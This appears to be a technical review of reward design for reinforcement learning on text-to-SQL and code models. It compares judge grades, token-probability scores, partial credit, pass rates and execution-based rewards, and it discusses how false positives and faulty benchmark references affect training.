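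The method could be adapted to grades for SQL, but the trainer would have to choose what the grades measure before data could be used to determine how far apart they are. If they measured the probability of returning the right result, "Good" would be worth 0, since a query with broken syntax returns nothing. If they measured how little repair a query needs, "Good" would be near the top.

### Judges that use only part of the scale

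Five grades help only if the judge gives different grades to queries in the same group. Suppose each attempt at a hard question has a 1 percent chance of being correct. Then the binary rewards in a group of eight are all equal about 92 percent of the time. If the judge spreads the failed queries evenly over the four lower grades, almost no group has eight identical grades. But if it gives 90 percent of the queries the same grade, at least 43 percent of groups do, assuming the grades are independent.

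Han and colleagues report an extreme example, in which 573 of the 600 scores they logged from a judge were exactly 1.0. The judge, a prompted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, rated the quality of plans for programs in one of their experiments. The policy writes the plan, and a second model, which stays fixed during training, writes the code from it. Half of the reward is the test result. The other half is the quality score multiplied by how much the plan raises the second model's chance of passing the tests.

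They prove that a judge like this adds no ranking. If it gives the same score c to every plan in a group, the expected reward of plan i is

0.5(1 + c) q_i − 0.5 c q_0

where q_i is the chance of passing with plan i and q_0 is the chance with no plan. Since c and q_0 are the same for the whole group, the reward ranks the plans by q_i alone, which is what the tests would have done without a judge. The argument is even shorter for rewards that are simply added together, as in the Novo Nordisk papers: adding c to every reward raises the mean by c and leaves every advantage as it was.

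The measured results are close to this prediction. Policies trained with the prompted judge passed 51.5 percent of problems across four sets of programming tasks, compared with 52.3 percent for policies trained on test results alone. Policies trained with a reward model that had learned to rank plans for the same problem did better, at 54.9 percent. So a quality score could help in this setup, but the prompted judge's scores varied too little to help. That judge was small and graded plans instead of finished code, so a stronger judge grading SQL may well use more of its scale.

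The proof concerns scores within a group of answers to the same question, so grades that vary across a whole dataset can still add nothing to GRPO. For example, a judge might grade every query for an easy question Excellent and every query for a hard one Bad. To detect this, a trainer has to count how often grades differ within a group.

### Ties and the quality of the trained policy

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) made such counts in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* and compared them with how good the policies became. Their September study covers written answers to medical and scientific questions, not code. The judge checks each answer against a list of weighted criteria, and the reward is the weighted total. In one version the judge marks each criterion true or false, and in the other it rates each from 0 to 10. Even the true-or-false version is finer than a binary reward,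 since ten equally weighted criteria can produce eleven totals.

The study measures the tie rate, which is the average share of pairs in a group that have equal rewards, and the uniform-group rate, which is the share of groups in which all the rewards are equal. If six of eight answers earn 0.8, one earns 0.6 and one earns 0, then 15 of the 28 pairs are tied. The tie rate is 53.6 percent, but the group isn't uniform, so the policy still learns from it. A binary reward ties at least 43 percent of the pairs in a group of eight, with the minimum reached when half of the answers pass. Five grades can reduce the tie rate to 11 percent.

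Ratings produced fewer ties than true-or-false verdicts in all eight combinations of policy, judge and subject, and fewer uniform groups in seven. The policies trained on ratings scored higher in 10 of 16 comparisons. They won seven of eight with the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, but only three of eight with the weaker one, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Finer verdicts seem to help when the judge is good enough to make the extra distinctions. However, a larger model graded the final answers, so these scores also depend on a model's judgment.

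Zhang and colleagues also changed how the judge worked while keeping true-or-false verdicts. With these changes, the number of ties predicted the results poorly. The table shows three of the changes. Each cell gives the figure before and after the change, and test scores run from 0 to 1.

| Change to the judge | Tied pairs | Uniform groups | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger judge, medicine: no written explanation | 34.8% → 69.4% | 6.2% → 38.8% | 0.261 → 0.262 | 0.321 → 0.323 |
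| Weaker judge, medicine: explanation after the verdict instead of before | 38.0% → 45.5% | 8.4% → 14.2% | 0.260 → 0.261 | 0.313 → 0.324 |
| Weaker judge, science: all criteria in one call | 26.3% → 63.6% | 2.6% → 33.8% | 0.558 → 0.547 | 0.516 → 0.494 |

All three rows are for the same policy, Qwen3-1.7B. In the first, the share of tied pairs doubles and more than a third of the groups become useless, yet the policy ends up no worse. Putting the explanation after the verdict increased ties for the weaker judge in all four combinations of policy and subject, and the trained policies improved on all eight tests. More ties go with a clearly worse policy only in the last row. The tie counts come from the first 80 steps of a single run for each setup, so the exact percentages may not be typical of the whole training.

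One plausible explanation is that some of the lost distinctions were noise. Two equally good answers should tie, and a judge that scores them differently pushes the policy in a random direction. A low uniform-group rate therefore doesn't show that the judge ranks answers correctly, although a high rate does show that training is wasting computing time.

### Token probabilities as a continuous score

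A trainer can get finer scores from the same five labels by using the judge's probabilities. Before a language model writes a label, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The usual procedure keeps only the label that the judge writes. The alternative is to multiply each label's value by its probability and add up the results. Suppose the judge gives C a 60 percent probability of Above average, 30 percent of Good and 10 percent of Bad. The score is

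0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.55

Another query might have the same most likely label but a 10 percent probability of Good and 30 percent of Bad, for a score of 0.45. The two queries would tie if only their labels counted, but using the probabilities gives them different scores. The trained reward model in *Correct Is Not Enough* calculates part of its score from probabilities in this way, with five classes for each of five criteria.

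The method also works with two labels. In Shen, Tu and Wang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge*, the judge reads a solution to a mathematics problem and has to answer "Yes" or "No". The reward is

1 / (1 + e^(−u)), with u = (log p(Yes) − log p(No)) / τ

The setting τ controls how sharply the score moves towards 0 or 1. When τ is 1, the formula reduces to p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No)), so probabilities of 0.6 for Yes and 0.3 for No give a reward of about 0.67. The judge has to produce only one token, so this takes much less compute than a written assessment.

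Before training, Shen and colleagues compared several kinds of score on two sets of mathematics problems, using a scale where checking against the known answer counts as 100. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, the probability score reached 88.0 and 93.0. Labels from 1 to 10 reached 86.5 and 87.5, even though the judge had a reference solution. This is some evidence for using probabilities, but a SQL judge with a reference query has a different task.

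Continuous scores also remove a protection that labels provide. Suppose four equally bad queries would all be labeled Bad, but their probability scores are 0.26, 0.25, 0.24 and 0.23. With labels, the policy learns nothing from the group. With probabilities, the advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, the same as for B, C, D and E. GRPO turns differences of a hundredth into a full-strength update, whether they reflect quality or a quirk of the wording. The formula of Shen and colleagues partly fixes this by setting every score below a threshold to 0. This restores the ties among answers that the judge scores as wrong, but also removes the signal that partial credit was supposed to provide.

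An average can also hide the judge's uncertainty. For example, the definitions allow query A to be graded either Excellent or Very bad. A judge that gives each grade a 50 percent probability produces a score of 0.5, the same as for a query that is certainly Above average. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that predicts a probability for each rating on an ordered scale, and uses the spread of those probabilities to measure confidence. For A, the spread would be as wide as the scale allows, a sign that the trainer should run the query instead of relying on its score.

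## Whether partly correct code should earn credit

Even if the judge never made a mistake, it would still be unclear whether a wrong query should earn anything. Suppose a user asks which French customers spent more in 2024 than in 2023, and the policy writes two kinds of query. The simple kind lists every French customer who ordered in 2024 but leaves out the comparison. That is one logical error, so the judge correctly grades it Above average, which is worth 0.5. The ambitious kind adds up each customer's spending in both years and compares the totals. It is right 40 percent of the time, and otherwise so muddled that it earns 0.

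Under the grades, the simple query earns 0.5 on average and the ambitious one earns 0.4. Under a binary reward, the simple query earns 0 and the ambitious one still earns 0.4. The grades therefore give a higher reward to a query that is always wrong than to one that often answers the question.

In a group of ten queries, five of each kind, two of the ambitious ones would typically be right. GRPO then gives these advantages:

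| | Each simple query | Each correct ambitious query | Each failed ambitious query | Sum over the five ambitious queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded reward | 0.14 | 1.57 | −1.29 | −0.71 |
| Binary reward | −0.50 | 2.00 | −0.50 | 2.50 |

The correct queries have the highest advantage under both rewards. But the five ambitious queries share code, such as the part that adds up spending by year, and training raises or lowers the probability of that code roughly according to the sum of their advantages. With grades the sum is negative, so training moves the policy away from the only approach that can succeed.

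To put this generally, let m be the credit for the simple query, p the chance that the ambitious one is right, and f its average reward when it fails. The ambitious query earns more on average if

p > (m − f) / (1 − f)

When failures earn nothing, an ambitious query earns more on average than a simple one only if its chance of success exceeds the simple query's reward. A simple query graded Good (0.75) would therefore earn more than any ambitious query that succeeds less than 75 percent of the time. If the judge grades failed ambitious queries Bad (0.25) instead of Very bad, the success rate needed to beat an Above average query falls from a half to a third, so an ambitious query that succeeds 40 percent of the time earns more. With a binary reward, any chance of success is enough, because the simple query earns nothing.

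The value of p also changes during training. Training reinforces correct ambitious queries most strongly, so the policy may get good enough at writing them to pass the threshold before it stops trying. Several studies have tested what happens in practice, but their rewards come from running code or checking fixed rules rather than from a judge, so their results apply to the five grades only by analogy.

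### Stalling on a mediocre answer

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed this race mathematically. They compare the reward used in training with a "ground truth", the reward that would express exactly what the trainer wants, and call any difference a reward error. If only correct queries are useful, 0.5 for a wrong one is an error in this sense, even when the judge has applied its definitions perfectly. Some errors do no harm, and some even help:

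| Reward error | Effect on training | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A bad answer earns more than the best one | Harmful: the policy can settle on the bad answer | A query that counts orders instead of customers gets the top grade, and the correct query doesn't |
| A bad answer earns a middling reward and is likelier than the best one | Harmful: progress can slow down | The simple query earns 0.5 |
| An answer earns the wrong reward, but one below the policy's starting average | Usually benign | A useless query earns 0.1 when the average is 0.4 |
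| An answer that the policy almost never writes earns the wrong reward | Benign | The judge overrates a very unusual query |
| A middling answer earns too little and is likelier than the best one | Can be beneficial | A correct but slow query earns 0, and the policy moves on to a fast one |

The third row doesn't cover the best answer itself, because underrating a correct query does real damage.

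The harm from middling rewards comes from the way training weights answers by how often they occur. In the simplest version of the model, where no two answers resemble each other, the score from which the policy computes an answer's probability grows at the rate

probability of the answer × (its reward − the average reward)

Suppose the correct query earns 1, a mediocre one earns 0.5, and everything else earns 0. If the policy writes the correct query 1 percent of the time and the mediocre one 30 percent of the time, the average reward is 0.16. The correct query's score grows at 0.01 × 0.84 = 0.0084 and the mediocre one's at 0.30 × 0.34 = 0.102, about twelve times as fast. If the mediocre query earned nothing, its score would shrink and the correct query's would grow.

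As the mediocre answer becomes dominant, the correct one becomes even rarer. Shang and colleagues prove that the resulting delay can be arbitrarily long if the correct answer starts out rare enough. If its starting probability is q, a policy that gets credit for the mediocre answer needs at least on the order of q^(−14/13) units of time to escape it, whereas a policy that gets no credit for it reaches a near-perfect reward within the order of 1/q. But making q a million times smaller increases the ratio between these bounds only about threefold, so the theorem alone doesn't show that the delay is large in practice.

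In their simulations, when the best answer earned a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and the rest −1, the policy first put most of its probability on the mediocre answer and stayed there. When the mediocre answer also earned −1, the policy moved directly to the best one.

The theory assumes a single problem, a very simple policy, and updates that use every possible answer instead of a sample, though simulations with sampled answers showed similar trends. It also assumes that answers don't resemble each other, and this is the assumption that matters most for SQL. When Shang and colleagues dropped it, they found that a mediocre answer similar to the best one need not hinder learning, because making one likelier also makes the other likelier. If making one likelier makes the other less likely, the policy may never reach the best answer. A query that lacks only a closing bracket is nearly identical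 to the correct one, so rewarding it probably does help. The simple query about French customers has little in common with the query that compares two years, so rewarding it may not help.

They also tested partial credit with GRPO on written instructions instead of code. Each prompt ended with two requirements that a program could check, such as starting the answer with a verb. Partial credit gave a Qwen3 policy with 1.7 billion parameters 0.5 for each requirement it met, while the binary reward gave it 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise. If the policy initially met one requirement much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the binary reward could teach it both. If it initially met the two about equally often, both rewards tended to work. The exceptions included cases where one requirement was much harder, but the policy learned both quickly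 with partial credit and the binary reward failed.

### Pass rates as rewards

For programs, the obvious form of partial credit is the pass rate. Li and colleagues compared it with the binary reward while keeping everything else the same. They trained three policies on problems from two collections, LiveCodeBench and LeetCodeDataset, and tested them on 403 others. Besides GRPO, they used RLOO, an algorithm that subtracts the average reward of the other answers in the group and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The table shows the percentage of test problems that each policy solved in one attempt, and in at least one of 16 attempts:

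| Policy and algorithm | One attempt, binary | One attempt, pass rate | 16 attempts, binary | 16 attempts, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3 4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

Rewarding pass rates made almost no difference to single-attempt scores, except for Qwen3, which did worse. With 16 attempts, it lowered scores in all four comparisons, though only by 1.7 to 2.3 points, or seven to nine problems. This is consistent with pass rates steering policies away from risky approaches that sometimes succeed, but the scores alone can't confirm this.

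Under GRPO, the DeepSeek policy at first learned clearly faster with pass rates than with the binary reward, but training with the binary reward then caught up. The early lead was smaller under RLOO. Li and colleagues suggest that GRPO's division by the standard deviation amplifies the advantages of partly correct programs when fully correct ones are scarce.

They also tried using pass rates as the reward for the first 256 of the 768 updates and binary rewards for the rest. The resulting model solved 40.6 percent of problems in one attempt and 57.8 percent in 16, practically the same as with binary rewards throughout, so this schedule avoided the loss but produced no gain. Giving harder tests more weight didn't help either, as that model solved 40.4 percent in one attempt and 55.3 percent in 16.

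Among the groups that had any differences in pass rate, 77.5 percent had at least three different values, so a lack of distinctions between programs was not the cause. Li and colleagues tested whether learning from these distinctions moved the policy toward correct solutions. They took a policy from early in training and 392 problems on which all 16 of its programs had failed, each with a correct solution written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. They applied one small update based on the pass rates and measured whether the correct solution became more likely. On the whole, its probability barely changed. When they added a rewritten version of the correct solution to the group, the update made the original noticeably more likely with either kind of reward.

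The result was weak because updates from some programs raised the probability of the correct solution while updates from others lowered it. One problem asks for each number in a grid to be replaced with the remainder when the product of all the other numbers is divided by 12345. One program multiplied everything together and divided by each number in turn. It passed 84 percent of the tests before the huge numbers made it too slow. Another used a better method but contained a mistake and passed fewer tests. Using pass rates as the reward therefore encouraged the first program, whose method was a dead end, and discouraged the second, even though it was easier to repair.

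DeepSeek-R1 then sorted the failed programs into "helpful" ones, which were close to the correct solution, and "harmful" ones, which used a different algorithm, ran too slowly or were fitted to the tests. Of the 392 groups, 318 contained both kinds, and in 116 of those the best harmful program passed more tests than the best helpful one. In 225 of the 392 groups, training encouraged at least one harmful program and discouraged at least one helpful one.

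That last figure probably overstates the problem, since a group counts if it has just one such pair among its 16 programs. The labels also come from a language model. The probability measurements track only one correct solution, so they would not detect an update that made a different correct program more likely. Still, both the measurements and the labels suggest that pass rates often rank failed programs badly.

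Much like the SQL judge, DeepSeek-R1 compared each failed program with a correct one and assessed how much repair it needed. A judge's grades might therefore avoid some of the misrankings that pass rates produce. But Li and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1's labels only for analysis, so their study doesn't show whether training on such labels would work better.

### Correcting and anchoring the pass rate

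Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary*, also found that raw pass rates can do more harm than good, but they blame the large number of easy tests. They used TACO, a collection of competitive programming problems, and counted a test as easy if over 80 percent of the programs their policy wrote before training passed it. For 53 percent of the problems, more than 90 percent of the tests were easy. The easiest way to raise a program's pass rate is therefore to pass a few more easy tests.

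Their method, VeRPO, gives each test the weight

e^(−2ρ) / (N + δ)

where ρ is the share of the group's programs that pass the test, N estimates how many tests have a similar ρ, and δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The numerator favours hard tests, and dividing by N stops a crowd of similar tests from dominating the reward. In an example from the paper, a problem has 100 easy tests, which 95 percent of programs pass, and 10 hard ones, which 20 percent pass:

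| | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tests passed | 90 | 50 |
| Hard tests passed | 0 | 5 |
| Pass rate | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Reward with extra weight for hard tests only | 13.5 | 10.85 |
| Reward with both corrections | 0.14 | 0.41 |

Only the full correction puts program 2 ahead. That ranking is debatable, because program 2 fails half of the tests that nearly every program passes. VeRPO also has an anchor, a separate reward that a policy earns only when its final program passes every test. It adds the advantages from the two rewards.

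The next table shows how much each part contributed for a Qwen3 policy with 8 billion parameters. The policy could make up to four attempts at a problem and saw the test results after each one. The figures are the percentages of problems solved in three benchmarks:

| Training reward | BigCodeBench Hard | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary, with GRPO | 43.3 | 30.5 | 31.6 |
| Pass rate only | 43.5 | 29.6 | 29.4 |
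| Corrected pass rate only | 45.2 | 31.1 | 37.6 |
| Pass rate with anchor | 44.3 | 32.0 | 35.8 |
| Corrected pass rate with anchor (VeRPO) | 45.7 | 33.1 | 40.4 |
| Anchor only | 44.3 | 30.6 | 34.7 |

The paper's largest gain is VeRPO's 8.8-point lead over binary GRPO on Codeforces. The anchor alone scores 3.1 points more than GRPO, possibly because VeRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation and its anchor gives a larger reward for success in fewer attempts. Partial credit adds the other 5.8 points. Without the correction, partial credit adds only about 1 point to the anchor.

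Averaged over all six benchmark scores, VeRPO beat binary GRPO by 3.1 points with several attempts and by 1.3 points with one. The single-attempt setting is closer to Li and colleagues' experiments with pass rates and to the SQL papers with five grades, and the corrected reward has a modest advantage there.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COBALT*, used a simpler remedy. COBALT is a method for training policies to revise programs over several attempts, and its main reward has four steps:

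| Tests passed | Reward |
|---|---|
| All | 1.0 |
| At least half, but not all | 0.2 |
| Some, but fewer than half | 0 |
| None | −0.1 |

COBALT's main reward uses four steps because continuous pass rates had encouraged policies, in preliminary studies, to keep producing partly correct programs. The paper gives no scores for those studies, but an example illustrates the problem. Fixing the remaining faults in a program that passes 95 of 100 tests raises the pass rate by 0.05 and COBALT's main reward by 0.8. By the earlier formula, an ambitious program that will either pass every test or fail them all needs more than a 95 percent chance of success to earn more on average than the unfixed program under pass rates, but only about a 27 percent chance under the four steps.

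The steps don't remove all partial credit. In a group of 16 with one correct program, one that passes half the tests and 14 that pass none, the partly correct program still has an advantage of about 0.8, compared with 3.7 for the correct one. COBALT's reward also includes a tenth of any improvement in pass rate over the best earlier attempt, and an adjustment for the format of the answer.

### Partial credit for SQL results

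Grading by execution can also give SQL queries partial credit. *Think2SQL* (Papicchio, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) compares the table that a query returns with the table that the reference query returns. Cell precision is the share of the returned cells that belong in the answer, and cell recall is the share of the correct cells that the query found. Another score compares the number of rows. A query that returns the right column plus an unnecessary one has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, but a binary reward would give it 0.

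They trained Qwen2.5-Coder policies on BIRD with this reward and with a binary one. The table shows execution accuracy on BIRD:

| Policy | Binary reward | Cell-level reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3B | 48.5% | 50.0% |
| 7B | 55.2% | 56.1% |
| 3B, after learning from worked solutions | 48.2% | 48.2% |
| 7B, after learning from worked solutions | 51.6% | 53.7% |

The cell-level reward did at least as well in every row, but its lead was never more than about two points. On the questions that BIRD labels challenging, the 3B policy without worked solutions did better with partial credit (33.6 against 27.3 percent), but the 7B policy did worse (38.5 against 40.6 percent).

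In a February 2026 revision of *Think2SQL*, Papicchio and colleagues studied newer Qwen3 policies, using about 20,000 GPU hours. They found that small policies needed partial credit and cautious scaling of the advantages, while large ones did well with binary rewards and more aggressive scaling. They conclude that no single reward is best for every model. The published version limits this conclusion to the Qwen3 family, and the runs used one fixed random seed, so the result needs to be replicated with other models and seeds.

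*SQL-ASTRA* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) extends partial credit to policies that run several queries before giving a final answer. After each query, the policy earns a score between 0 and 1 for how well the returned columns match the correct ones. A second reward covers the whole sequence and is higher when the queries improve steadily. The reported gain over GRPO with a binary reward is 5 percent on BIRD. That figure is for both rewards together, so it doesn't show how much partial credit would achieve by itself.

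Two other SQL studies give more reason for caution. In *ACE-SQL* (2026), one part of the system selects the columns that a question needs, and another writes the query. Rewarding the selector only for an exactly right set of columns improved the selector's score by 2.7 points. A reward with partial credit improved it by only 0.8 points and made the full system 1.5 points worse than before reinforcement learning. *ACE-SQL* attributes this to partial credit favouring sensible but incomplete selections. The selector also got a signal far more often than the query writer, so its updates could dominate the training of both.

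In *TRUST-SQL*, the policy has to discover the database's tables and columns itself and can earn a separate reward for identifying the right ones. Giving that reward only when the final query also returned the right result mattered more than whether the reward included partial credit. This rule, called a gate, keeps the policy from earning credit for a good intermediate step when the final answer is wrong.

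Rewards based on results also rank queries differently from the judge. In the earlier example about French customers in 2024, the query that counts orders and the one that searches for "FR" both return the wrong number, so a cell-level reward gives them the same credit, only for returning one row. Under the judge's definitions, the query that counts orders ranks above the one that searches for "FR", and the query with the missing bracket ranks above both, although it returns nothing. A gain from cell-level rewards is therefore weak evidence about whether the judge's ranking would help.

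### Why the results differ

Model size explains less than the *Think2SQL* results suggest. Li and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both trained Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters. Compared with binary rewards, raw pass rates lowered the model's single-attempt score by 2.2 points in Li and colleagues' study, while VeRPO raised its average score by 3.5 points in Wang and colleagues' study. The studies used different problems and settings, but the design of the reward probably mattered too.

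Model size may partly be a proxy for how often the policy finds a complete solution. If the policy never finds one, it learns nothing from a binary reward, so partial credit can do little harm. If it finds one occasionally, the binary reward already favours that solution, and partial credit can draw the policy away from it. The choice is harder between these extremes. A solution with a probability of 0.1 percent appears in only about 1.6 percent of groups of 16, so the policy learns very slowly from binary rewards, but the theory of Shang and colleagues predicts that partial credit will pull it especially strongly towards a common mediocre answer.

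The LLaMA policy in *Sparks* began GRPO with 9.1 percent accuracy on BIRD. Even if every question had been equally hard, nearly half of its groups of eight would have contained no correct query, so partial credit could help, at least at the beginning. The case for it weakens once most groups contain a correct query, and the warm-up experiment suggests that switching to binary rewards at that point does no harm.

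The extra reward for a complete solution also seems to matter. On Codeforces, adding only VeRPO's anchor to the raw pass rate improved the result from 29.4 to 35.8 percent. With five equally spaced grades, moving from Above average to Excellent adds 0.5, which is far more than a program gains by passing the last of 100 tests but less than COBALT's 0.8. But the cell-level rewards in *Think2SQL*, which have no special bonus for a correct result, did slightly better than binary ones, so a large final step isn't always essential.

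The judge's labels are too coarse to show whether a partly correct answer leads towards a correct one. A query that lacks only the word DISTINCT and a query that omits the comparison between two years both contain one logical error, so the judge grades both Above average. The policy can fix the first by adding a word, but it has to restructure the second. Rewarding both with 0.5 could therefore speed up learning in the first case and stall it in the second.

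A trainer could distinguish these cases with the one-update measurement that Li and colleagues used. It requires a correct solution to each problem, which text-to-SQL datasets already include. The trainer could take groups in which every query is wrong, apply one small update based on the judge's grades, and check whether the reference query becomes more likely. Since a question can have several correct queries, the trainer should repeat the check with correct queries written differently. If none becomes more likely, the grades are changing the policy without moving it towards a correct answer.

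## What tests and query execution get wrong

Query C, which counts orders instead of customers, got a reward of 0 from execution because it returned 65 instead of 40. If no French customer had ordered more than once in 2024, C would have returned 40 and received the full reward despite being wrong, which is called a false positive. Binary rewards also produce false negatives, in which correct code gets a reward of 0. Both errors are common in text-to-SQL.

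### Wrong queries with the right result

*The Stochastic Shift* (2026), which compares ways to evaluate generated SQL, describes a real case like C. A query lacked a required DISTINCT but passed the execution check because the benchmark's database happened to contain no duplicates.

*SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) measured how often accepted queries differ from the reference. The SpotIt program translates each accepted query and its reference into logical constraints. A solver then searches for a database on which the two return different results, starting with one row per table and going up to five. SpotIt runs both queries on any database it finds to confirm the difference.

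SpotIt checked the answers that ten text-to-SQL systems gave to BIRD's 1,533 development questions. The best system had 1,094 queries that passed the execution check, but for 207 of them (19 percent), SpotIt found a database on which the query and the reference returned different results. Counting such queries as wrong lowered the ten systems' accuracy by 10 to 14 percentage points and moved the leader to fourth place.

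However, some mismatches occur because the reference query is wrong. Klopfenstein and colleagues checked 50 of the leader's mismatches by hand and found that the generated query was wrong in only 26 percent. In most of the others the reference was wrong, and a few questions were ambiguous. If that sample is typical, about 5 percent of the leader's accepted queries were really wrong.

Zhu and Choi (2026), in *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, looked for the same problem while training Kimi-K2.6, a large open-weight model. They used VeriEQL, the checker that SpotIt extends, on the rewarded queries over 300 training steps and found that between 29 and 38 percent were not equivalent to the reference. The share didn't fall as the model improved. In one example, the reference averaged the totals of a customer's orders, while the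 model's query averaged the prices of single items. The results matched because each of that customer's orders contained only one item.

Zhu and Choi gave a reward of 0.8 instead of 1 for a match that VeriEQL refuted. They kept most of the reward because the checker can fail too. Under GRPO, the effect of this discount depends on the rest of the group. A refuted match has an advantage of −1.73 when grouped with three confirmed matches, but +1.73 when grouped with three failed queries, the same as if it had earned the full reward.

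Trainers can also run every query on several databases. Klopfenstein and colleagues took the databases that revealed errors in one system's queries and used them to test the other nine systems, which lowered accuracy by up to one more point. In *Bounded Semantic Planning and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL* (2026), a database with extra rows revealed the errors in eight of nine queries written to count rows the wrong number of times, while four correct queries still passed.

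A person can add database rows to expose a particular mistake. Jin and Zhu did this for 6 of 100 BIRD questions in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026). One question asked which driver had the slowest lap. The database stores lap times as text, so a query that sorts them alphabetically puts an 11-minute lap before a 2-minute one. The original data didn't expose this error, so they added an 11-minute lap.

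### Correct queries that score zero

Testing on more databases doesn't help when the question is ambiguous. One BIRD question asks how many male patients had a test in certain years and met some other conditions. The reference query counts examinations, which would suit someone studying the hospital's workload, while a generated query counted each patient once. Klopfenstein and colleagues consider both readings reasonable. Both queries return 2 on BIRD's database, so execution accepts either. If one of the matching patients had two matching examinations, the results would differ and execution would reject the generated query, which would be a false negative.

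The expected format can also be unclear. Jin and Zhu found seven questions in Spider 2.0-Snow, a newer and harder benchmark, that don't mention that a query must remove quotation marks from its results to be marked correct.

Row order and ties can cause correct queries to fail and wrong ones to pass. If a question asks for the movies with the most ratings and the reference returns only one row, a query that correctly lists every tied movie scores 0. If a question asks for any two papers by an author, a query that returns a different valid pair also scores 0. But when a question asks for the top five products in order, BIRD's usual comparison ignores order, so it accepts the right products in the wrong sequence. Zhu and Choi gave such questions their own comparison rules. They also changed questions whose correct result is empty, because a policy can earn full marks on those with a query that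 always returns nothing.

The largest source of false negatives is probably the reference itself. Several audits have counted questions with at least one error in the question, the reference query or the background information supplied with it:

| Audit | Questions checked | With an error |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Zhu, BIRD Mini-Dev | 498 | 52.8% |
| Jin and Zhu, Spider 2.0-Snow | 121 | 62.8% |
| Zhu and Choi, BIRD training set | about 2,500 | 61.1% |
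| Zhu and Kang, BIRD training set | 600 | 62.0% |

The last of these audits is from Zhu and Kang (2026), *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. All four come from overlapping teams at the University of Illinois, and other reviewers have found fewer errors. An earlier audit by the company Arcwise found errors in 32.3 percent of BIRD Mini-Dev, and *MCI-SQL* (2026) corrected 412 questions in BIRD's full development set, about 27 percent. The count depends on how closely reviewers look and what they consider an error, but even the lowest figure is too high to ignore in training.

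Jin and Zhu reviewed 100 development questions, corrected 48 of them, and tested 16 systems again. The accuracy of one system, CHESS, rose from 62 to 81 percent. On 12 of the questions, correcting only the reference changed the verdict on CHESS's query from wrong to right. In five of those cases, the old reference had lacked a DISTINCT, the same mistake as in query C, so execution had rejected queries that avoided it.

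### Training on faulty references

A faulty reference does more damage in GRPO than a coincidental match. Suppose the policy writes A (correct), C (no DISTINCT), D (several mistakes) and E (no query):

| Situation | A | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reference, some customers ordered twice | 1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Correct reference, no customer ordered twice | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
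| Reference lacks DISTINCT, some customers ordered twice | −0.58 | 1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

When a wrong query happens to return the same result as the correct one, training encourages both. If the reference itself is faulty, training encourages the wrong query and discourages the correct one.

Zhu and Kang measured the effect of faulty training questions by training five models on 600 BIRD questions, once in their original form and once after correcting the 372 faulty ones. On Arcwise's corrected version of BIRD Mini-Dev, models trained on the original questions had 5.7 to 12.1 percent lower accuracy than those trained on the corrected set. An algorithm designed to compensate for noisy rewards did not reliably help. The corrections covered questions and background information as well as references, so the gap isn't due to bad references alone.

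Zhu and Choi found that training on uncorrected BIRD data lowered Kimi-K2.6's accuracy by 7.0 and 5.0 points on two corrected benchmarks, while training on about a quarter as many corrected questions raised it by 7.2 and 5.0 points. One model trained on uncorrected data used DISTINCT correctly in only 5 of 30 problems that required it, which suggests it had learned the annotators' mistake.

Replacing execution with a judge would not necessarily fix this. The judge in the Novo Nordisk papers doesn't see the user's question, so it would probably grade C Excellent if the reference lacks DISTINCT. A reviewer that sees the question and can query the database is more likely to notice the omission, but the one Zhu and Choi used found only 24.5 percent of the errors in their sample, so human experts had to find the rest. Of the experts' first corrections, 16.2 percent failed a second expert's review.

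### Test sets that accept wrong programs

For ordinary programs, the usual weakness is too few tests. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested how much this harms training on MBPP, a collection of short Python problems with about three tests each. MBPP+ extends it with about 105 more tests per problem. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model on 250 problems, using either the original tests or only the additional ones as the reward. Each version had five runs of 400 steps, with everything else the same.

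Before collecting the data, Zhang preregistered the main comparison and its success criterion, a loss of less than 1.5 points on new problems. The policies trained on the additional tests scored only 0.20 points higher, with an upper confidence bound of 0.75. A difference of 0.75 points would still be large relative to the gain from training, which was only 1.6 to 2.9 points.

The original tests rewarded some wrong code. About 15 percent of the programs they accepted failed the additional tests. Zhang examined all 2,821 of these programs and confirmed that 48 percent were wrong. Many of the others failed because of faults in the additional tests, such as inputs that the problem didn't allow. Larger test sets therefore introduce false negatives.

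These false positives did little measurable harm, apparently because the policy didn't learn to produce more of them. Their share of the accepted programs stayed roughly constant, and the untrained model already made many of the same mistakes. The share didn't grow with two other small models either, even in runs twice as long. Still, in 12 percent of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program was a false positive, so training encouraged only wrong code in those groups.

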